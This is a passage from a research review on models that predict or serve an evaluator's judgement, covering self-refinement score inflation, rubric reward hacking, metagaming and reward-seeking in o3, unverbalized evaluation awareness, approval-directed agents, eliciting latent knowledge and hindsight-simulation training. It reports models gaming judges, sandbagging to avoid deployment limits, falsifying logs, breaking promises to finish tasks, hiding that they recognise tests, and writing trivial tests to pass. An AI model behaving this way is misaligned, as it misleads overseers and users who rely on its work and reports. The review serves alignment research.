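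The same loss could affect other models that learn to predict scores. In post-completion learning, and in the last stage of Tan and colleagues' mathematics training, reinforcement learning rewards an accurate score or verdict but not an accurate explanation before it. A correct score may be enough for choosing between finished drafts, but a model that has to write a better draft also needs to know what lowered the score. Rewarding only the score doesn't ensure that the model's explanation is right.

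## When the model serves the imagined evaluator instead of the task

A model that revises its work to suit an evaluator's predicted judgement can go wrong in two ways. The prediction may be false, so that changes meant to improve the text make it worse. Or the prediction may be accurate, and the model may follow it even when the evaluator's preference conflicts with what the user asked for. More accurate predictions would prevent many bad revisions, but they would also help a model that seeks approval to gain it.

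### Rising scores and falling quality

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) showed the effect of false predictions using college application essays. (This is not the Pan team that studied engaging social-media posts.) One language model played both author and judge, with the same rubric for both roles. The judge scored an essay from 1 to 10 on grammar, depth, detail and style, gave an overall score, and suggested improvements. The author then rewrote the essay, and the cycle ran five times. The researchers started from 23 human-written essays and ran the experiment with GPT-3.5 and with GPT-4.

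They also hired 23 people with a background in the humanities to score the versions using that rubric, with three people scoring each version. Nobody scored two versions from the same series of rewrites or saw the judge's comments, so a scorer could not reward a rewrite just for following earlier advice.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose far above the human scores, and in the last round the human scores fell while the judge's stayed high. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. On the other criteria, the human scores either stopped improving after the first revision or fell in the last few rounds.

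One of the essays was about leading a school choral speaking team. The judge gave an early rewrite a 7 for depth and asked for more reflection on how the experience had shaped the writer. The author changed "heavy rain" to "torrential rain", made a few similar substitutions, and added two sentences. These said that the experience had shaped the writer's understanding of leadership, but included little reflection on how. The judge raised the depth score to 9. In the next round the author returned the essay unchanged, and the judge lowered the detail score from 9 to 7, so some of the change in scores was due to chance.

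The repeated exchange inflated the scores. When a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 saw one version of an essay at a time, without the conversation, its scores stayed close to the human ones. Self-preference can't be the whole explanation, since the fresh copy was the same model.

Pan and colleagues varied how many earlier rounds the author and the judge were given. When both roles got the same number, the judge's scores clearly diverged from the human scores, and the gap was larger with three earlier rounds than with one. When one role got more than the other, the gap was not statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. It is unclear why a difference of two rounds should prevent this, and with only 23 essays, the study could have missed a real gap. Still, the result fits Christian and Mazor's finding that an answer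 from a fresh copy of the model helps more than an instruction to disregard earlier context.

GPT-4 showed less of the effect. Its judge was also too generous, but human scores rose for later versions of its output. A comparison of two models can't show whether size or some other difference was responsible, and both models are now several generations old.

### The same divergence in training with rubrics

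*Rubric Dropout* (2026) finds a similar pattern when developers use rubric scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. It describes training runs on medical and scientific questions. Every 20 steps, two judges scored the model's answers to a separate set of questions. One judge also supplied the training reward. The other was a stronger model from a different family, and its scores did not affect training.

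The training judge's scores kept rising, while the stronger judge's scores rose and then fell. The training judge also wrongly marked more and more criteria as met. Generosity alone would not explain why the training judge's scores rose while the stronger judge's fell, because a judge that was simply too generous would add about the same amount to every score.

The rubric can also be at fault. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives examples of poor responses that earn full marks under rubrics written by language models. If a rubric omits an essential criterion, a response can violate that criterion without losing any reward. A more careful judge would notice when a summary falsely claims to list every drug allergy, but would have no reason to deduct marks for an invented diagnosis if no rubric item covered invented content.

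*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) collects earlier warnings about the method, including that improvements under a model's own grading may not carry over to stronger evaluators and that a fixed rubric becomes outdated as the model changes. *Rubric Dropout* therefore proposes a reward that varies during training, which makes it harder for the model to succeed with a simple template.

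These experiments change the model itself, whereas GPT-3.5 changed only the essays. In both cases, the score became less informative as the model did more to raise it. Developers with an independent judge can stop training when that judge's scores peak. A model that revises alone has no independent judge, which is a reason to limit the number of rounds of revision.

### Reasoning about grading and oversight

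None of this shows that a model was aiming at approval. GPT-3.5 may have been trying to write better essays with a poor idea of what makes an essay better. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its evaluator and bases its behaviour on what it believes the evaluator rewards. The evaluator may be a judge in training, the scorer of a test, or a monitor that watches the model in use. The definition applies whether the model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to itself.

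Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter article about the same research, gives the example of a model that has learned to skip difficult software tests. It may do this out of habit, without considering an evaluator. A reward-seeking model, however, can behave very well if it believes that the evaluator rewards good behaviour.

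Researchers can look for reward-seeking in the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied this reasoning in OpenAI's o3 and newer models. Schoen works at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and Nitishinskaya at OpenAI. They use *metagaming* to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task's scenario. The word comes from tabletop games, where players sometimes choose a character's actions using knowledge the character doesn't have.

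In one test, the model had to fix a software problem that had no solution, and could falsely report success. It reasoned about whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its work. In another, the instructions forbade using code for intermediate calculations. The model considered whether anyone would see that it had used code, then followed the instruction. Both count as metagaming, although the model acted correctly in the second. Such reasoning counts even if the model is wrong about how its work is checked or never decides whether it is in a test, but not if the task description supplies all the information about the checking.

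Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied o3 during reinforcement learning meant to make it more capable, before any safety training. They used a language model to flag metagaming in o3's reasoning. Metagaming became more common in both capability tests and alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Explicit remarks that a task looked like an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples in the alignment tests, even though the training included no tasks of that kind. Such remarks stayed at zero in the capability tests.

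Longer reasoning does not explain the increase. In Log Falsification, a test in which the model is under pressure to falsify safety records, metagaming became steadily more common while the length of the reasoning hardly changed. Training seems to have made the model more inclined to think about evaluation, but it did not become much better at distinguishing tests from real conversations when the researchers asked it directly.

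Incentives also affected how much the model reasoned about the evaluation. In a question-answering test called Sandbagging QA, the model learned that a score above a certain threshold would prevent its deployment, and this reasoning increased during training. It did not increase when Schoen and Nitishinskaya reversed the rule so that a low score would prevent deployment.

Behaviour did not consistently worsen as metagaming increased. In a test where the model could give a safety board false copies of its earlier answers, metagaming increased but the rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it had started. Successful reward hacking in the training tasks remained very rare, and the researchers found no cases of the model adopting a malicious persona.

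Safety training reduced metagaming in some tests but not in others. Between the end of capability training and the released version of o3, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% of samples in the impossible programming task. In Sandbagging QA, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In Log Falsification, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%.

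Metagaming is rare in ordinary use. In the study, published on OpenAI's alignment research blog, reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with Codex, the company's programming agent, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. The two figures come from different models, so they aren't comparable. A co-author later added that it was almost absent from very simple programming tasks, single questions about AI research, and most tasks where the user had explicitly permitted a risky-looking action. It was common when the model had to fix bugs in a larger program.

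### Changing beliefs about what the evaluator rewards

A model can reason about its evaluator and then ignore the evaluator's wishes, or follow those wishes without writing about them. Højmark and colleagues therefore tested whether a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the evaluator change. They began with programming style choices that have no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks around text.

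To create a belief, the researchers describe a fictional world in which an authority has a certain preference. A language model expands the description into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers. The researchers then train the model under study on these documents until it absorbs the claim. The documents describe what the authority prefers but not how AI models respond, so the model can't copy a described response.

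Putting the claim in the prompt would be easier but less reliable. The model might not believe it, or might recognise that it is being tested and give the response it thinks the real evaluator wants. In some trials of this kind, models sided with the user because they expected the evaluator to reward that.

A single belief is not enough either, because a model that learns the evaluator prefers single quotation marks and starts using them may have inferred that users like them too. In an early trial, the researchers used a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. It learned from the documents that EU law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style.

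The test therefore sets the evaluator $G$ against another authority $D$, such as users or the developer. One copy of the model learns that $G$ prefers feature $f$ and $D$ prefers its opposite, $\neg f$. Another copy learns the reverse. If $R$ is the share of outputs with feature $f$, the measure is

$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

Suppose the first copy uses single quotation marks 80% of the time and the second 30%. The 50-point gap shows that the model tends to follow the evaluator. A negative gap would show that it tends to follow the other authority. Most comparisons use log-odds instead of percentages, because a feature that already appears 98% of the time has little room to increase.

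The researchers checked the method on three versions of GPT-OSS-120B. They had trained one to please the evaluator, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each version had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the evaluator. The researchers think this training was too weak to overcome the original model's preference for the evaluator.

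A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to reward hack. After this training, the average gap in favour of the evaluator on one style feature rose from 33 points to 86 for GPT-OSS-120B and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so the training seems to have made the models more responsive to the evaluator in general.

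Højmark and colleagues then applied the test to four stages of o3's capability training, again before any safety training. They made 36 copies of the model at each stage to cover every combination of features, authorities and opposing beliefs, and averaged the results over 14 sets of programming tasks. The gap in favour of the evaluator grew during training, whether the other authority was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Gaps between those other authorities changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks but weaker and less certain on the other two.

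The most striking result comes from a test of honesty in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can finish its task only by using it. Some copies of the model learned that the evaluator rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. Others learned the reverse. Between an early and a late stage of training, the rate of broken promises rose from 40% to 87% in the first group and fell from 24% to 9% in the second. The gap in log-odds grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. A similar change appeared in another test, Log Falsification.

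The late model already broke promises at close to the 87% rate before it had seen any of the documents, so the documents did not teach it to break them. Learning that the evaluator rewarded honesty almost eliminated the behaviour. In that condition OpenAI's leadership supposedly wanted the task finished, so the model was honest against the developer's stated wishes. The test shows whose preferences the model follows, and following the evaluator's can make it more or less honest.

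The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one training run of one family of models, and mostly from short programming tasks. The versions studied lacked the safety training that the released o3 had. The documents may have changed more about the models than the intended belief, although the researchers examined several other explanations for the trend and found none sufficient. Models sometimes failed to recall the new claims in complex tasks, so a small gap there would not prove that a model ignores its evaluator.

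### The sceptical reading

Critics object that thinking about an evaluator can be an ordinary part of working out what a task requires. A student writing a history exam essay thinks about what the examiner wants, and nobody regards this as neglecting the question. Whether the marking is part of the task's scenario depends on what the prompt writer intended. The model can find that out only by thinking about the writer, which might itself count as metagaming.

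One of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's own examples supports the objection. The o3 model received a benchmark question and was asked whether the text was "part of a process by which developers oversee your behavior". The phrase is vague. The model tried to work out who had written the question and what answer they would accept, and it is hard to see how else it could have answered.

Critics also argue from everyday experience that models don't always pursue an evaluator's approval. If they did, they would waste a lot of effort looking for marking schemes that don't exist. Højmark and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model that the independent evaluator METR had tested with a particular setup. Yet some regular users have hardly ever seen it cheat in their own programming work. One explanation is that models pursue scores when a task looks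 like a graded exercise and behave differently in an open-ended conversation. Some annoying habits, such as stock phrases, may just be left over from training. They often persist after the user complains, whereas a model trying to please its user would drop them.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya had already described metagaming as broadly useful and not harmful in itself. Replying to the critics, one of the authors accepted that the concept is loose and needs a better definition, but defended the disputed example as a case of reasoning too tangled to classify as simply good or bad. The author considered other examples clearer because the model reasons about monitors and rewards that do not appear in the task. The author also disputed the critics' evidence from everyday use, because other users do regularly see models cheat in ordinary programming work.

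The contrastive-belief test is a stronger reply because it doesn't require anyone to decide where a task's story ends. If the evaluator and the user want different things, a model only trying to understand the user's request should follow the user. At least one critic accepts that models adapt to what they believe the evaluator wants, and disputes only how much this affects everyday use. Højmark and colleagues also expect reward-seeking to depend on context and limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, so the disagreement is narrower than it seems.

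Sceptics could still explain the programming-style results as ordinary inference. Nobody had told the model which quotation marks to use, so it broke no explicit instruction by following the evaluator. The honesty results are harder to explain this way, because the model made a promise and then broke it to finish the task.

### Anticipating needs and seeking approval

Anticipating a reader's needs and seeking an evaluator's approval lead to the same output whenever the evaluator rewards what the reader needs. If a doctor wants a patient's summary to include every allergy, a model will include them whether it is trying to help the patient or only to please the doctor. High scores can't be used to tell these motives apart, and neither can more training on such cases, because both kinds of model earn the same reward.

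A helpful model and a reward-seeking model can behave differently when the evaluator is mistaken and the model has the correct information. Suppose the doctor believes that the patient has no allergies, but the notes being summarized record a serious reaction to penicillin. Both models could predict that the doctor will doubt a summary that mentions the allergy. The helpful model could respond by quoting the entry and its date, while the reward-seeking model could leave the allergy out. A model that reports what its overseer would conclude, instead of the correct information it has, is sometimes called a human simulator and would also omit the allergy.

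Another test is to give the model an instruction that conflicts with what the evaluator rewards. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number, while a stray block of data described an evaluator that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. Its reasoning referred to satisfying the evaluator, which suggests that it had not simply mistaken the data for part of the user's request.

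This test is harder to apply when the evaluator is also the user. If a doctor has complained about long summaries and doesn't specify a length for the next one, they probably want it short, and a model that shortens it is being helpful. But if the doctor explicitly asks for a full account, a model that still shortens it to suit the earlier complaints is putting its prediction above the instruction.

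Training a model to predict critiques, as Song and colleagues did, teaches it more about the evaluator but doesn't determine how it will use what it learns. Running the contrastive-belief test before and after such training would show whether the training also makes models more likely to favour the evaluator's preferences over the user's.

### Recognition that a model does not mention

Researchers can't rely on written reasoning to tell these cases apart, because a model may recognise an evaluation without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked the models after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation, the detection rate was 12.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 45.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. But the rate at which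 they mentioned it unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Someone reading only the reasoning would have concluded that Opus 4.6 was less aware of evaluations.

The model may not have recognised the evaluation while it was working, since the later question may itself have prompted the thought. The reason metagaming fell in Log Falsification is also uncertain. The released o3 may have learned to be honest for the right reasons, or it may have stopped writing about oversight. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell which.

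A model's internal activity can also provide evidence. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of grading in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing an internal representation of the evaluator changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. According to Anthropic, most of the changes were in habits of style and presentation.

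To test such methods, researchers need to know when a model has recognised an evaluation. Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognised one, without mentioning this recognition in its written reasoning. They then tried three kinds of method for reading the model's internal activity, including ten simple classifiers, but none reliably predicted when the sign would appear.

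Donnelly and colleagues' model recognised mostly obvious tests. When the prompt identified it as the kind of model that uses the sign, it added the sign to 99.7% of its answers on a multiple-choice knowledge exam. It added the sign to only 5.0% of its answers to a standard set of harmful requests, compared with 14.8% of its answers to messages from real users. When the prompt also stated that the interaction was an evaluation, the figure for harmful requests rose to 94.3%. They regard this as an easy case for the detection methods, because the model relied on obvious cues and the sign itself expressed its recognition.

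## Imagining an evaluator who knows more

A perfect prediction of an evaluator's judgement includes the evaluator's mistakes. Suppose a patient's notes record a penicillin allergy on page 40, the doctor has read only the first ten pages, and a model's summary of the notes leaves the allergy out. The doctor will approve the summary, and a model that correctly predicts this approval has no reason to revise the summary. The model could instead predict how the doctor would judge the summary after studying all the notes, or after seeing the patient react to penicillin.

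In each case the text and the doctor stay the same and only the doctor's information changes. If $I$ stands for the information and time the imagined evaluator has, the model chooses

$$y^* = \arg\max_y \mathbb{E}\big[s(x, y \mid I)\big].$$

Predicting a doctor's judgement from the information the doctor has now is ordinary evaluator simulation. Imagining that the doctor has had time to reflect helps when the evidence already exists and the doctor has overlooked it. Imagining that the doctor has seen the consequences helps when the evidence doesn't exist yet, such as evidence of whether the patient will tolerate a new drug. Both changes make the prediction harder to check. A doctor can give a quick verdict in a minute, but a considered one may take hours, and some consequences take years to appear.

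### Approval-directed agents

*Approval directed agents*, an essay on Arbital by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, proposes building AI systems that act on the judgement an evaluator would reach after reflection. In its example, an AI agent called Arthur estimates how a person called Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In the simplest version, Hugh would have a few hours to rate each action from 0 to 1. Because this process is hypothetical, the real Hugh can oversee many such agents without rating anything.

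The usual alternative is an agent that pursues a goal by any means it finds. In chess, such an agent plays whatever moves win, while Arthur plays moves that Hugh would think good, so Arthur can't use a brilliant move that Hugh would never understand. Christiano accepts that the less able of the two limits the quality of the decisions, but the imagined Hugh can be much more able than the real one. He can think for longer than would be practical, use powerful computers and assistants, or have hindsight. He can also judge small steps, such as which lines of play to explore, and not just the final move.

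The main argument for the proposal is that it makes mistakes easier to notice and correct. A system with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error, because correcting it would interfere with the goal. By contrast, if Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur just works carelessly, and Hugh will probably notice. Arthur would also accept changes to its design whenever Hugh would approve of them. This argument is weaker if Hugh's errors lead him to approve of actions that conceal the problem.

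An imagined evaluator who knows more can also encourage recklessness. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Hugh could avoid this by marking Arthur down for crossing without knowing the bridge was safe, or by penalising a collapse much more than a needless detour. If a detour always earned 0.995, Arthur would take it.

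### Objections to maximising predicted approval

Critics argue that an agent looking for the highest rating will find the plans that Hugh overrates most. Suppose Hugh would wrongly give the top rating to one plan in 10,000, and no sound plan scores above 0.95. An agent that considers three random plans has about a 0.03% chance of finding one that Hugh wrongly gives the top rating. An agent that searches a million plans will find about 100 of them and choose one. More reflection by Hugh would make such plans rarer, but a wider search could still find them.

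Christiano replies that Arthur could also choose its internal steps by approval. It would then look for errors in Hugh's ratings only if Hugh would approve of looking for them. Critics answer that Hugh can misjudge internal steps as well, so the same problem arises there. A companion essay, Arbital's *In defense of maximization*, suggests that the overseer could use other AI systems to find misunderstandings and the strongest objections before rating an action.

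Arthur also needs examples of the judgement it is supposed to predict, and people rarely record what they would think after hours of reflection. Christiano expects a capable system to learn general patterns, for example that Hugh disapproves of actions that take control away from him, and to consult Hugh when unsure. But in studies of ordinary evaluators, models often predict even an individual's quick judgements poorly. Very long reflection might also change what Hugh cares about, or convince him that he is living in a simulation, so Christiano prefers a few hours of thought under normal conditions.

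Even many successful tests would not show that Arthur had learned to predict Hugh's considered judgement rather than his quick one. The two usually agree in simple cases, so an agent that had learned only the quick judgement would pass tests on those cases and fail in harder cases where the two differ.

### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, examine a similar ambiguity in systems that answer questions. In their example, an AI system operates a vault to protect a diamond. A predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. People judge the forecast videos, and the system carries out a plan whose video looks good. Some of these plans might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake, or feed the camera a false picture. To forecast the false picture correctly, the predictor has to represent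 the tampering somewhere in its calculations, but the people watching the video can't see that tampering.

Developers could add a *reporter*, a part of the system that answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. They would train it on simple cases where people are confident of the answers, and hope that it also answers truthfully in harder ones. But training might produce either of two kinds of reporter. A *direct translator* puts the predictor's information into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every position in the room, the translator finds where the diamond is and reports that. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and reports that conclusion.

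| What happens | What the camera shows | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it and hacks the camera | The diamond | Yes | No |

If people label only cases they understand, both reporters fit the training data perfectly. If people make mistakes, training favours the human simulator. For example, if ten of 1,000 labels are wrong, the simulator can match all 1,000, while the direct translator matches 990.

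Better-informed evaluators would catch more tampering, but they may not remove the ambiguity. Christiano and colleagues imagine a person who operates the vault, secretly exploits a software fault and then labels the result truthfully. An observer who checks only for other faults would miss the exploit, so a reporter that simulates this observer would score worse in training. But a reporter could instead simulate an observer who checks for every fault a person could think of. That reporter would score as well in training as the direct translator, yet it would still miss an attack that relied on physics no human understands. AI assistants could teach people the physics, but this might take far more computation than training the predictor.

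The same objection applies to the imagined Hugh. If his reflection uses only the video and concepts that people already have, even a very thoughtful Hugh can still believe the diamond is safe.

A contest for solutions drew 197 proposals. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* sorts most of them into families and gives a counterexample to each family. One family would reward reporters for giving different answers in situations that look identical on camera, because the human simulator gives the same answer in both. But a reporter could get that reward by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any story consistent with the video. The organisation wanted a method that works even in the worst case, so its counterexamples show that these methods could fail but don't measure how often they would.

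The same uncertainty applies to training on predicted approval. Feedback modelling rewards a model for predicting what the evaluator wrote, including any mistakes. If developers then ask the model what a better-informed evaluator would write, it may use information the real evaluator lacked, or it may still give the real evaluator's view. Developers can't tell from the training data which it will do unless some of the judgements come from evaluators who knew more.

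### Training with descriptions of the evaluator

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model extrapolate to a better evaluator. They labelled each training example with a description of the flawed evaluator behind it, then gave the trained model a description of a better evaluator that did not appear in training.

In one experiment, Qwen2.5 7B had to decide whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. If the answer was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for saying so and $s$ for agreeing with the user. During training, $s$ varied from 0.5 to 1.5, and a label described how suggestible the evaluator was. When the label then described an evaluator who could not be swayed, the model wrongly agreed with users 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% after training without labels. The 21.6% is an average over nine training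 runs, and results varied widely because the model learned to respond to the label in only six of them.

This extrapolation is easier than the one the vault requires. Whenever $s$ was below 1, truthfully correcting the user was rewarded more than agreeing, so the model saw many examples of this. The researchers also knew exactly how each evaluator was flawed, whereas nobody knows which of the vault's labels are wrong.

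In the other experiment, Llama 3.1 8B was trained on labelled articles written from four political perspectives, two progressive and two conservative, and then given the label "unbiased". Its responses were even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% after training without labels and 49.4% after training with shuffled labels. The original model, without this training, scored 82.0% when told to be unbiased, although it refused more often. The labels therefore recovered less than half of the even-handedness lost through the biased training. An unbiased evaluator's views also fall between the progressive and conservative ones, so this experiment tests balance more than superior knowledge.

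### Judging after simulated consequences

Another approach is to show the evaluator the results of the user's decision before asking for feedback. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) developed Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (*RLHS*), in which a language model simulates those results. The method uses the imagined evaluator only during training, and the finished assistant answers without simulating anything.

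The method responds to a weakness in ordinary feedback. When users rate advice immediately, they have to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself can influence the guess. Let $z$ be the user's state of mind after the conversation, $b(w \mid z)$ the user's beliefs about the world $w$, and $P(w)$ the simulator's beliefs. $U(w, z)$ is the expected benefit of what the user goes on to do. In simplified form, the two kinds of feedback measure

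$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim b(w \mid z)}[U(w, z)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim P(w)}[U(w, z)].$$

If an assistant falsely claims that a television has 8K resolution, the claim changes $b$ and so raises the foresight value. The claim does not change $P$, as long as the simulator doesn't take its facts from the conversation. In the simulation, the user buys the television, it turns out to lack 8K, and the evaluator marks the advice down.

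Liang and colleagues tested this on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. In each task, the assistant saw a table of three options with prices and eight other features. The user had a requirement but couldn't see the table, so had to rely on the assistant to choose an option or none. Llama 3.1 70B played the user, simulated the outcomes and compared pairs of conversations to produce the training data.

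True utility is scored as 0 if the user chooses nothing and −1 if the chosen option fails the requirement. Otherwise it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. A user who pays $1,250 when the cheapest suitable television costs $1,000 gets 0.8. The table gives results for Llama 2 7B as the shopping assistant after reinforcement learning. Satisfaction is on a scale from −1 to 1.

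| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After outcomes simulated by Llama 3.1 70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After outcomes simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Immediate feedback left users very satisfied, although they would have done better to buy nothing. Hindsight feedback made the advice modestly useful on average. In the other two tasks, immediate feedback also raised satisfaction while lowering true utility, and hindsight feedback raised utility. On general hallucination tests unrelated to shopping, Llama 3 8B averaged 0.44 before training, 0.43 after immediate feedback and 0.50 after hindsight feedback.

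The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two versions of Llama 3 8B. Each person received a product requirement, asked the assistant about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return it.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
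|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first ratings hardly differed, so developers who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the better assistant. These results are stronger evidence than the simulated ones because people made the decisions and gave the ratings. But the study covered only ten scenarios, and each requirement was a single feature that anyone could check after the purchase. Medical or financial advice seldom has such a clear outcome.

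### Projecting consequences over years

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind Support Vector Rubrics, project consequences much further ahead in *Beyond Reactive Safety*. A language model reads a request and a draft response and lists events that could follow if someone acted on the response. It then lists what could follow from those events, and so on, giving each event a likelihood, a severity and a timescale of days, months or years. It picks the most important events, identifies the groups they would affect, and writes comments from each group's point of view. The responding model uses these comments to revise its draft. Developers can also train a model to prefer the revised responses, which avoids running the simulation for every new request.

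In one example, a car engineer asks for software that detects an emissions test and temporarily changes the engine's performance. The first response explains how to build it. The simulation predicts an investigation and public anger, and the revised response advises against the plan. The case imitates the Volkswagen emissions scandal with the names and dates removed. But the model may still have recognised such a famous story, so a successful prediction here is weak evidence that it can foresee new events.

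GPT-4o compared the revised responses with those from other methods on three sets of safety prompts. When a 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna wrote the responses, the revised ones beat those produced by a debate between several copies of a model in 92%, 76% and 54% of comparisons. The method did worst on the set with long, misleading stories, which could hide the harmful request from the simulator. On 100 new prompts with indirect dangers, its accuracy in identifying harmful requests also exceeded that of the other methods by more than 20%.

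These results are harder to interpret than those from the shopping experiment. Liang and colleagues could check whether the user got a suitable product, whereas Sun and colleagues had no record of what would have happened if someone had followed the advice. GPT-4o may have preferred the revised responses because they discussed risks more, whether or not those risks were likely.

A good simulation doesn't guarantee a good revision either. In another example, a user planning to rob a shop asked how long to make the getaway driver wait. The simulation correctly included frightened residents and the police among those affected. The revised response urged the user to reconsider but still advised keeping the wait as short as possible.

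### When the simulated consequences are wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight can help even if the simulator makes mistakes, because those mistakes don't depend on what the assistant tells the user. Suppose the simulator gives the wrong result for a random 20% of purchases. A suitable television then appears suitable 80% of the time and an unsuitable one 20% of the time, so honest advice still earns more. In support of this argument, using the assistant's own, weaker model as the simulator lowered true utility only from 0.18 to 0.12, far above the −0.71 from immediate feedback.

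The argument doesn't cover consistent errors in the simulator's beliefs. If the simulator always overrates one brand, an assistant can score higher by steering users towards that brand without making any false claims. Independence also fails if the simulator is given the conversation and treats its claims as true. A false claim about 8K would then appear in the simulated outcome too, and the evaluator would approve of the advice with more confidence than before.

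Liang and colleagues also prove that the feedback approaches an ideal judgement as the evaluator sees further ahead. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and each step counts for a fraction $\gamma$ of the one before, the error in comparing two outcomes after $N$ steps of hindsight is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}}{1 - \gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the error from stopping early is at most about 1.09 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. But a longer simulation also gives the simulator more chances to make mistakes. If each event in a chain has an 80% chance of being right when the earlier ones are right, a chain of five has only about a 33% chance of being entirely right. Sun and colleagues classified 71.6% of the errors in their projected events as errors of cause and effect. They did not report how many projections contained an error, and their method does not model uncertainty about which events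 follow which.

Errors like these can be hard to notice without real outcomes. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) finds faults in simulated users by comparing their conversations with those of real users, because a description of a user can look reasonable and still produce the wrong behaviour. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026) has an agent predict whether its action will succeed, then uses the gap between the prediction and the result to adjust the agent's training. Neither check can be made in time for advice whose effects take years to appear.

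### Using real outcomes

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* that real outcomes can make a model a much better judge. They tested a model called JEV on simulated household tasks, such as heating a mug and putting it on a table. When JEV chose the actions itself, it often put the mug down cold, and it completed only 42.9% of tasks. But when JEV scored another model's actions after seeing whole attempts, and these scores were added to the usual reward in training, the other model's success rate rose from 72.8% to 82.9%.

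The improvement depended on asking JEV whether each action had helped to achieve the goal. When JEV was instead asked whether the task would succeed after each action, the trained model reached only 69.3%. Every action in an attempt leads to the same final result, so the second question hardly separated useful actions from useless ones. Likewise, a model that imagines a doctor with hindsight should assess whether the summary contributed to the patient's recovery, since a patient may recover despite a bad summary.

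Rewarding a model for real outcomes also gives it an incentive to influence how those outcomes look. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a programming agent that writes tests and then writes code to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write very simple tests that were trivial to pass. An evaluator who saw only that the code had passed would approve of both the tests and the code.

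Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, therefore excludes later outcomes from the reward. At each step the agent maximises

$$r^I + r^A,$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be. The agent gains nothing from making later tests easier unless the overseer already thinks that is a good idea. In the experiments this prevented the trick, and it worked even when the forecasts were somewhat inaccurate. Making approval depend on outcomes could bring the problem back.

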